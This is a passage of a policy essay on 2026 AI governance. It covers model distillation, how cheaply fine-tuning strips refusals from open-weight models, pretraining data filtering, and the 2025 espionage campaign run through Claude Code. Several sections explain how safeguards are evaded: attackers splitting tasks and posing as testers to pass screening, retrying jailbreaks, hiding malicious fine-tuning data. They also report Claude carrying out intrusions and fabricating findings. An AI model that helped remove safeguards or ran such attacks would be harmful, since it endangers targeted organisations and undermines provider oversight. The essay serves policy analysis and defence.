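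But a small amount of the right data can make a big difference, as DeepSeek's experiment with R1 showed. There is some outside evidence that Moonshot had valuable data. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight researchers from seven institutions suggested in August that Moonshot may have found a way to extract the hidden reasoning of American models. Anthropic's September report mentioned one distillation case involving a model in the Fable or Mythos class. This was presumably Fable, since Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos.

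The most plausible account is that Moonshot built most of K3 itself and used answers from American models to improve it in the later stages. It is hard to say whether Fable's answers made much difference. Three weeks is enough time to collect a lot of useful data but not much time to train on it, test the result and release it.

A Reuters report of November 26, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), gives better evidence that distillation matters, because it describes what happened when copying became harder. According to the report, Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the project said this was partly because of improved safeguards against distillation. A source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work,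 and that the company had begun using Google's and Meta's models instead.

These safeguards caused delays, which suggests that distillation contributes to Chinese AI development. But development also continued without it. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that same week, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

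The sources were anonymous, and it's hard to separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the new American rule on renting chips abroad. Z.AI's source expected that rule to delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot, which rents its computing power overseas, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

### What the old control on weights would have done

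The control on model weights that the Commerce Department repealed in November would not have stopped any of this. Moonshot didn't need Fable's weights, and the control didn't apply to K3's because Moonshot published them. A stricter control on weights would also have failed, because a rival needs only an account to copy a model through its API.

Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important, because rivals need advanced chips to train on the answers they collect. That seems right, though the controls would slow large projects like K3 more than small ones.

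### How far a provider can defend itself

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that the provider can prevent the copying more cheaply than anyone else because it can see who opens an account, how they pay and what they ask. Stout thinks the government would make the problem worse if it restricted open models while providers neglected their own security, because the restrictions would protect those companies from the consequences of their mistakes.

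Anthropic has built software that looks for signs of distillation and of coordination between accounts, and it shares its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has tightened its checks on education, security-research and startup accounts, which fraudsters had abused most often. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The November delays suggest that measures like these have had some effect.

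But they have limits. A rival that can't easily copy Claude can copy another good model, as Moonshot reportedly did when it turned to Google and Meta. It can also train on Claude conversations bought from resellers, without opening an account. Anthropic can discourage this by breaking up the networks that collect the conversations, but it can't remove conversations already sold.

The most effective defence on record is to restrict who can use the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, but copying a model through a handful of vetted customers would be much harder. This defence also means that nearly everyone else has to do without the model.

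Weaker defences also harm honest customers, mainly through false accusations. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would catch 21,600 fraudulent accounts and flag almost 100,000 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged accounts would be honest. Providers can reduce false accusations by checking flagged accounts more carefully before acting, but the checks take time and may require customers to hand over private information.

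The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This is clever because a copier who gets a refusal will try another account, while one who gets slightly worse answers may train on them without noticing. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without noticing, and a startup might build a product on them. If the company banned the account instead, the customer could at least appeal.

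Hiding the model's reasoning also makes it harder for doctors, engineers and safety researchers to find mistakes in its answers. Some honest customers pay directly for the fraud, since the networks often run on stolen credit cards and access keys stolen from real companies.

A company that secures its API annoys customers and loses some sales. It benefits from keeping its model's abilities away from rivals, but it doesn't bear most of the harm if someone later uses a rival's unguarded copy in a cyberattack. So although Stout is probably right that providers are best placed to prevent distillation, they may do less to prevent it than the public would want if they are left alone.

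### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

The simplest legal claim is breach of contract, because providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. A provider can enforce this immediately by closing the account. Getting compensation is harder, because the account may be under a false name, and whoever is behind it may be in Beijing and may have bought access through a reseller who also broke the rules. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so Anthropic can't use its terms against someone in the United States who has only downloaded Kimi K3.

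Copyright fits distillation poorly, although it can bind people who never agreed to the provider's terms. American copyright law requires a human author, and Claude's answers generally don't have one. Anthropic and OpenAI also give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. Even if the answers were protected, copyright would cover their wording and not the skill behind it. A student model can learn to fix bugs the way Claude does without keeping any of Claude's sentences.

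AI companies would also be in an awkward position if they brought such a case, because they trained their own models on other people's writing and have defended this as lawful. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". If a court ruled that a student model infringes its teacher's copyright, it might also have to rule that the teacher infringes the copyright in the several million books it was trained on.

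Trade-secret law has a better chance. It protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it forbids getting that information by misrepresentation, a description that fits using a fake account. But the law allows reverse engineering, and an answer that a provider sends to any paying customer is hardly secret. The strongest claim would concern the model's hidden reasoning, which providers do try to keep secret. Even then, the provider would have to show what the rival took and that it ended up in the student model.

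The main US law against computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without permission. Using a stolen access key probably breaks it. Breaking the terms of an account that a customer was entitled to open may not, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using information for a forbidden purpose if they were allowed to obtain it. Accounts opened under false names fall somewhere between these two cases. The White House has concluded that this law and the federal trade-secrets law are not enough to deal with large-scale distillation, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

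### Sanctions and new bills

Hours after Kratsios's post, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that "open source is not open season on American IP". He said sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List were "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. Foreign organisations on the list need special permission to receive American goods, software or technology.

Putting Moonshot on the list could hurt the company by making American chips and software harder to get. But as Stout points out, the list restricts exports to Moonshot, while an American who downloads Kimi K3 is receiving something from it. Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act could cover purchases from Moonshot, such as an American company paying for its API. But a ban on downloading Kimi K3 for free would run into the act's protection for informational materials, which courts relied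 on when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Congress has been considering a more specific measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved without objection by late July 2026. The bill would have the government publish a list of companies that carry out distillation attacks and could lead to sanctions against them. According to 何's summary, critics think the bill relies too much on whether a company broke a provider's terms of service, which are private contracts that the provider can rewrite at any time. They would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying of a model's abilities. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company and to protect open-source development and safety research.

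These are good suggestions. Safety researchers also send models large numbers of repetitive questions, and a provider shouldn't be able to put them under suspicion of theft by changing its terms. The demand for evidence seems especially reasonable given the confusion in the September advisory about which models DeepSeek had copied.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it and to put the accused companies on the Entity List. In October, members of both parties proposed a more modest bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would not punish anyone, but it might help smaller providers that can't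 afford a team of investigators.

### Once the student is public

Penalties against Moonshot would not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. Those copies would work as well as before even if a court found that Moonshot opened fake accounts, took Fable's hidden reasoning and trained K3 on it. The same would be true if Moonshot paid damages and the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List.

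Nobody could remove Fable's contribution from the file, either. Training on each answer slightly changes a very large number of weights, and millions of other examples push the same weights in other directions, so K3 doesn't contain a separate piece of Fable that a court could order Moonshot to return. Even if Moonshot obeyed an order to delete its copy and stop distributing it, other people would still have copies, and most of them would have had no part in the distillation.

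The government could do more to limit how American businesses use the model. Stout mentions bans on government purchases and an order like the one the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Such an order might stop an American cloud company from offering K3 to its customers. These measures apply to transactions and services rather than the file itself, so they would not affect someone running K3 on a private server in Brazil.

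Almost any legal remedy for distillation has to work before the student model is released. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying while the new model was still in training, so there was time to cut off the accounts. The White House accused Moonshot six days after K3 came out.

### Lost sales and lost safeguards

American companies and officials usually complain about two harms at once, though either can happen without the other. The first is commercial, as when Anthropic spends heavily to develop an ability and a rival gets some of it cheaply and sells it for less. The second is the harm that people may do with a capable model that lacks the safeguards of the model it was trained to imitate.

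Suppose a rival copies Linnet's skill at drafting contracts, adds excellent safeguards and undercuts Linnet's price. Linnet's developer has a real grievance, but hardly anyone is less safe. Now suppose Linnet's developer distils its own model into a smaller one that keeps the chemistry and hacking skills, and publishes the weights without safeguards. This could be far more dangerous, though it breaks no terms of service and steals nothing.

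The commercial harm isn't always bad for the public. Stout notes that cheap open models push prices down and make defensive tools more widely available, and that American companies can still compete on quality and cost. The usual reply is that companies won't invest billions in new models if rivals can copy them within months. That could become a serious problem, but so far the fear of copying hasn't visibly discouraged American companies from spending enormous sums.

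Hansen gives a reason to connect the two harms. If distillation shrinks America's lead over China, American companies will feel more pressure to rush, while a larger lead would give them time to develop their models safely. This is plausible, but it depends on companies spending the extra time on safety rather than on extending the lead. They also compete with each other, and blocking Moonshot does not ease that competition.

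The safety harm depends on what the student model can do and who can use it. Anthropic found that the campaigns mostly targeted reasoning, programming and tool use. These are ordinary commercial skills, but a model that is very good at writing software and carrying out long tasks will usually be better at hacking too. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese research into distilling Western models for the armed forces. An army that wants a model for planning cyberattacks would presumably remove any safeguards that came with it, so the worry in this case is mostly about the model's abilities.

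A law written to prevent the safety harm would therefore be quite different from the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its requirements would depend on whether the student had dangerous abilities, whether the student's developer had tested it and what would happen if the weights became public. They would be the same for a student trained with permission from the teacher's developer. The act targets companies that copy without permission, so it could punish a rival for copying Linnet's harmless skill at drafting contracts but not cover the unguarded chemistry model that Linnet's own developer gave away.

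## Fine-tuning after release: what happens to safeguards on downloadable weights

If Linnet's developer publishes the weights, the model's refusals last only until somebody fine-tunes them away. Experiments since 2025 show that this costs very little. Teaching a model dangerous facts that its developer kept out of the training data is harder, but the computing can still cost less than $100.

### Why refusals are cheap to remove

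A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, on billions or trillions of tokens (fragments of text). It learns to refuse requests only afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says this later training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the weights.

Faced with a dangerous chemistry question, Linnet might have a 98% probability of opening with an apology and a 2% probability of starting an answer. Either way, its weights contain the chemistry needed for the rest of the answer. Fine-tuning only has to reverse those probabilities, and a handful of examples can be enough to do so for many other requests too. A company can even cause this change by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data.

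*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models. The altered models were scored from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests, counting only those that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general test of ability. At least one attack pushed the score above 0.74 for every model, including five versions of a Llama model that researchers had trained to resist tampering. The models were all fairly small, and the score measures willingness to help more than the damage the help could do, but the result should still worry people who rely on refusals.

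Researchers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the best of these defences last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

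### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published its weights in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure how a model behaves as released, but they are of very little use in predicting what someone could turn it into.

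Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly 0% and left it about as capable as before. They then trained it further to be good at biology and hacking, and compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

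In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The extra training barely improved hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. On the simulated company networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

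OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level, and the company published the weights. That was reasonable given the evidence, though the evidence had gaps. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try adding back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the Chinese models, which probably made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported an attack of this kind before release.

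The hacking result was soon out of date. In 2026 the British and American government testing institutes gave Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 got through 17 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Its safeguards didn't block the hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so nobody had to remove its refusals first. The altered gpt-oss was limited in 2025 mostly by its lack of general competence, and newer models are much more competent.

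### Leaving the knowledge out

An alternative to training a model to refuse is to keep it from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological weapons. A simple program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, they used a small AI classifier to keep some of the harmless flagged documents during the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

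The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, but about as well as before on everything else the researchers tested. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the rival defences.

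Missing knowledge is harder to restore because it consists of many separate facts, which an attacker has to find and supply. Teaching a model one fact about a virus doesn't teach it the next, whereas training it to stop refusing one question more or less trains it to stop refusing in general. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data therefore works for knowledge but not for tendencies. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output, presumably because rudeness doesn't require precise information.

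O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "is not a very large amount" for a safeguard to withstand, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts one such run at about $50 of rented computing. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, such a run takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, or about a two-millionth of the extra training that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed before a fine-tuned open model needed a licence. A training-compute threshold low enough to catch this sort of modification would also catch almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

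O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle. The research texts they used and the matching tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that material was deliberately fairly harmless. Gathering dangerous material would take expertise that most would-be attackers lack. I expect this to stop amateurs far more often than government laboratories, though a laboratory with the right experts also has less need of the model.

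Later studies have made the picture more precise without changing it much:

- Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models that work with protein sequences instead of words, and left out the proteins of viruses. The larger the model, the more this hurt its performance on viruses. But once the researchers had the missing sequences to train on, restoring nearly all of the lost performance cost about $80 even for the largest model.
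- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with "unlearning", in which a developer tries to erase knowledge after training. With 1.8 billion parameters, the most thoroughly filtered model needed 13 times as much text to catch up as the one that had gone through unlearning, and the gap grew with model size.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge, their harmless stand-in for the dangerous kind, throughout pretraining. Undoing this in a model with a billion parameters took over 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone.

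Nobody has shown that Glarou and Jaggi's factor of 20 carries over to the *Deep Ignorance* models. If it did, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, which might deter only casual attackers.

Partial filtering of training data may have no effect, because half of a very large dataset can still contain most of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

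Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Another defence, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the passages this way, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself.

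O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model might add little. This is partly right, but a model can also read many papers quickly and explain how they fit together, which is the part a novice finds hard. However, experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and a model without knowledge of a field might search it poorly for the same reason. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

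The same weakness could be useful on a hosted model, because the provider could train the model without the dangerous material and supply that material only to researchers it has vetted.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the trouble with hacking

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security exercises in the later practice tasks. It removed both before training the version it released, but kept the ordinary programming.

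Moonshot then tested how well both versions could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81%. The original Kimi K3 had managed 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). So the new training would have added 57.5 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

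The likely explanation is that hacking is largely ordinary programming. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake and work out its consequences has most of the skills needed to exploit it, and every company that buys a coding model wants it to have those skills. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs. Moonshot also started late, removing nothing until K3 had finished pretraining.

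Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because developers very rarely say how much a safeguard of this kind achieved. But it ran the test itself, on its own private benchmark. The 81% also describes the model as Moonshot released it. The weights have been public since November 4, so that figure is only a floor on what people can do with them, and it is already very high.

### Fine-tuning on someone else's servers

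A provider that sells fine-tuning as a hosted service keeps the weights. It can inspect the customer's data before training, test the result before anyone uses it, and shut the model down later. Hossain and colleagues note that some defences work only in this setting, because they require the developer to control the fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards.

These checks miss many malicious fine-tuning jobs. Some attackers use data in which no single example looks harmful. Egler (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that examines the training data and compares the model before and after fine-tuning. In more than 1,400 audits, covering eight strong attacks, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. As with detectors for distillation, most alarms would be false. If one job in a thousand were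 malicious, the agent would raise about 18 false alarms for each attacker it caught.

Even so, an attacker who gets past the audit is in a much weaker position than one who downloaded the weights, because the altered model never leaves the provider's machines.

OpenAI, one of the largest sellers of fine-tuning, is phasing out its self-serve service, a change it announced to developers on May 7, 2026. According to *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027 and can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. Tessl, a software company, wrote that customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services. Presumably some of OpenAI's customers will switch to those, and others will download an open-weight model and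 fine-tune it where nobody checks the data.

### Rules that apply before publication

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If somebody had found a comparable problem in gpt-oss, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

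A duty on an open release therefore has to take effect before publication. It also has to cover the model an attacker could make from the file, because a test of the published model's refusals measures behavior an attacker can remove in an afternoon. OpenAI accepted this in its model card for gpt-oss, which says that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. A law could require every developer of a sufficiently capable open model to do what Wallace and colleagues did, and to publish before-and-after figures like Moonshot's.

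Such a law should scale the test to what the model can do, because OpenAI can afford an attack with a seven-figure budget and a university group can't. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of this kind, with more openness as developers demonstrate more safety. Fine-tuning methods will also improve after release while the weights remain available, so a model that only just passes the test probably shouldn't be released.

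Developers can get practical experience with a model by offering it through an API before publishing its weights. Moonshot already does this, perhaps for commercial reasons. It opened access to K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27, and it waited about as long with K3.1 Pro. Eleven days is not much time to discover how people misuse a model, but a regulator could ask for longer, and the developer can still cancel the release at any point before the weights are published.

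Once a model's weights are published, a rule on services no longer has an obvious provider to apply to. American export controls generally don't cover published software either, and European law has its own test for when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Regulators can still target the companies that host copies and those that build products on them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that reaching these companies is enough to make a ban on a dangerous model worthwhile, since most people would get the weights from a repository such as Hugging Face or run the model on a big cloud company's servers. This works best for models as large as Kimi K3, which is about 1.56 terabytes, and much less well for one as small as gpt-oss.

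### The argument over open weights in 2026

On July 24, 2026, two days after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the letter went from 25 signatories to 77 within days, and that OpenAI and Google were among those who signed later. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nearly 200 startups had already written to the president asking him not to ban American use of Chinese open-weight models.

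The signatories' main argument is that power becomes concentrated if only a few companies can offer advanced AI, because everyone else depends on those companies' prices and permission. The signatories have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models and Meta publishes weights. The argument is still good, and the shutdown of Fable 5 made it look better.

They also argued that open weights give defenders the same tools that attackers have, and let outsiders study models in ways that closed models don't allow. I think the research argument is clearly right. Hossain and colleagues could tamper with 21 models only because the weights were available, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could attack them. The defensive argument is more doubtful. Hugging Face did need an open model to investigate its break-in, but attackers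 benefit too, and they can act before defenders such as hospitals have installed their updates.

Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, had not signed, replied on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He did not accept that openness reliably favours defenders, and he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has money at stake too.

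Much of the disagreement is about "marginal risk", the danger an open release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton made the idea central to the debate in 2023, and it resembles the incremental-risk test for withdrawing a hosted model. OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss when it found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

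How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on the comparison. Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro by saying that it was still behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months, but the providers of those models can block an attacker. The fair comparison for an open model is with what people can already run without a provider watching. By that standard, going from 33% to 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test is a very large step. Wallace and colleagues add that developers should also look at a model's absolute abilities, since small steps add up.

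The government has mostly left open models alone. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which developers may give officials up to 30 days of access to an advanced model before its release. MacCarthy reported in August that the programme apparently excluded open-weight models, and thought this made no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into an outside company's systems during security testing, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. It would be strange if publishing the successor's weights exempted it from review.

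I think reviewing an open model's safeguards is useful even though anyone can remove them, because reviewers can remove them too and test whether the resulting model is harmless. If they do this before release, the developer can still easily decide not to publish. MacCarthy answers the usual objection that such reviews are pointless by arguing that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. I find this reply weaker, because the provider of a closed model can watch for fine-tuning and stop it, and distillation produces a different model.

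MacCarthy is more persuasive about enforcement. Critics say a ban would only stop law-abiding Americans, since everyone else could download the file abroad, and he answers that people say the same about gun control. A ban would at least make a dangerous model inconvenient to get, and most people who misuse models are probably not very determined. But an American review can't stop a Chinese company from publishing in China, so he also wants the two governments to cooperate on the most dangerous abilities, which seems necessary but rather hard.

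Congress has argued more about China than about safeguards. In September lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese open-weight models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone networks later had to replace at a cost of billions. One of its examples is Airbnb, where an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on servers in the United States, and Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer for them.

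The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's copy or read its customers' messages, so in that respect the arrangement is safer than using a hosted model from any country. The committees are more convincing when they warn that a model's weights could contain behaviour that ordinary tests don't detect, and that companies may come to depend on future versions that Chinese developers could stop giving away.

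The committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. The restrictions would apply to companies that deploy the weights, but would depend on a model's country of origin. An American open-weight model with K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would be allowed, and people could remove its refusals just as cheaply.

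## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude and misuse of hosted models

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that spies were using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. It used Claude through accounts, like any other customer, and didn't have the model's weights, so the case is a good test of how much control a provider has over a model on its own servers.

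### What Claude did for the spies

The group built a program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. The program divided each break-in into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Most of the other tools were ordinary open-source programs that companies use to test their own security. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it, and Claude did most of the work in between. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

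Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, but it didn't explain what it was counting. It based the estimate partly on speed, because at the busiest times Claude handled several operations a second, which nobody could do by typing. That speed is strong evidence that software was running the attacks, but it doesn't support any particular percentage. The humans in Anthropic's example did less than 10% of the work in most cases if it is measured by hours, but they did far more if it is weighed by importance, because they picked the victims, built the program and decided what to steal.

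Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle now, because models have improved a lot since 2025.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming China. It also left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious code, that security companies usually publish to help others detect the same intruder. Several security researchers complained about this at the time, and some doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic said. In 2026, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, still introduced the case with the words "by Anthropic's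 own account".

Anthropic's basic account is credible because a company has little reason to invent espionage by its own customers, although the story also made its product look impressive. Most of the doubts concern who the spies were and how much human help the operation needed. Neither question matters much for assessing how Anthropic's controls worked.

### From opening an account to losing it

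A provider's first chance to stop a customer like this is at signup, when it can check an email address, a payment card and a location, and ask for official identification. These checks catch careless people and make each new account more expensive. They are much less effective against an intelligence service, which can forge documents, or someone who buys access from a reseller. OpenAI (2025) described an operator linked to Russian-speaking criminals who managed several ChatGPT accounts while developing malware.

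The provider screens customers' requests. The model can refuse them, and separate classifiers can check both requests and replies. OpenAI has also added classifiers that examine a model's internal activity for signs of a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

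This is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals are therefore much more useful if the provider notices the first few attempts and acts against the account.

Screening failed in the espionage campaign because the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and each job they gave Claude looked reasonable by itself. A bank's own testers also scan its servers and check for weak passwords. When an attacker sends the same request as a tester, a filter can't tell them apart, so the provider has to look at what else the customer has been doing.

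Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a spy, and spies send a certain kind of request 1.3 times as often as honest customers do. One such request barely changes the odds that an account belongs to a spy. But if the requests are independent evidence, 50 of them from one account multiply the odds by 1.3⁵⁰, or about 500,000. The odds are then roughly five to one that the customer is a spy. Real requests aren't fully independent, so the evidence builds up more slowly.

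If the same spy spreads the 50 requests evenly over five accounts, the odds that any one account belongs to a spy rise only by a factor of 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, to about 1 in 7,000. The provider can recover the evidence by linking the accounts, which is one reason to check identities even though some customers will lie.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, though by then the group was already inside some networks. OpenAI has since given its monitoring systems more context on customers it considers high-risk, so they can catch misuse spread over several conversations.

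A provider cannot see what a customer does with another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people it banned were increasingly using several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) described a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to plan automated phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal information) that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. In such a case, OpenAI might see only the planning, while the company running the other model sees only the messages. OpenAI also confirmed that one actor it had disrupted was one Anthropic had recently reported.

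Once Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign, it spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them. A provider can impose a ban immediately, without a court order or the help of a foreign government. But a ban only ends the account's access to the model. Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams, who could presumably stay there without Claude. Banned users can also come back, as did an influence operation, probably from Russia, described in OpenAI's 2025 report.

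Anthropic's warnings to affected organisations, the authorities and other companies in the industry probably mattered at least as much as the bans. An organisation that knows about an intruder can change its passwords and shut the intruder out. Anthropic could also see attacks on about 30 organisations, while each victim could see at most the attack on itself.

### What providers caught in 2026

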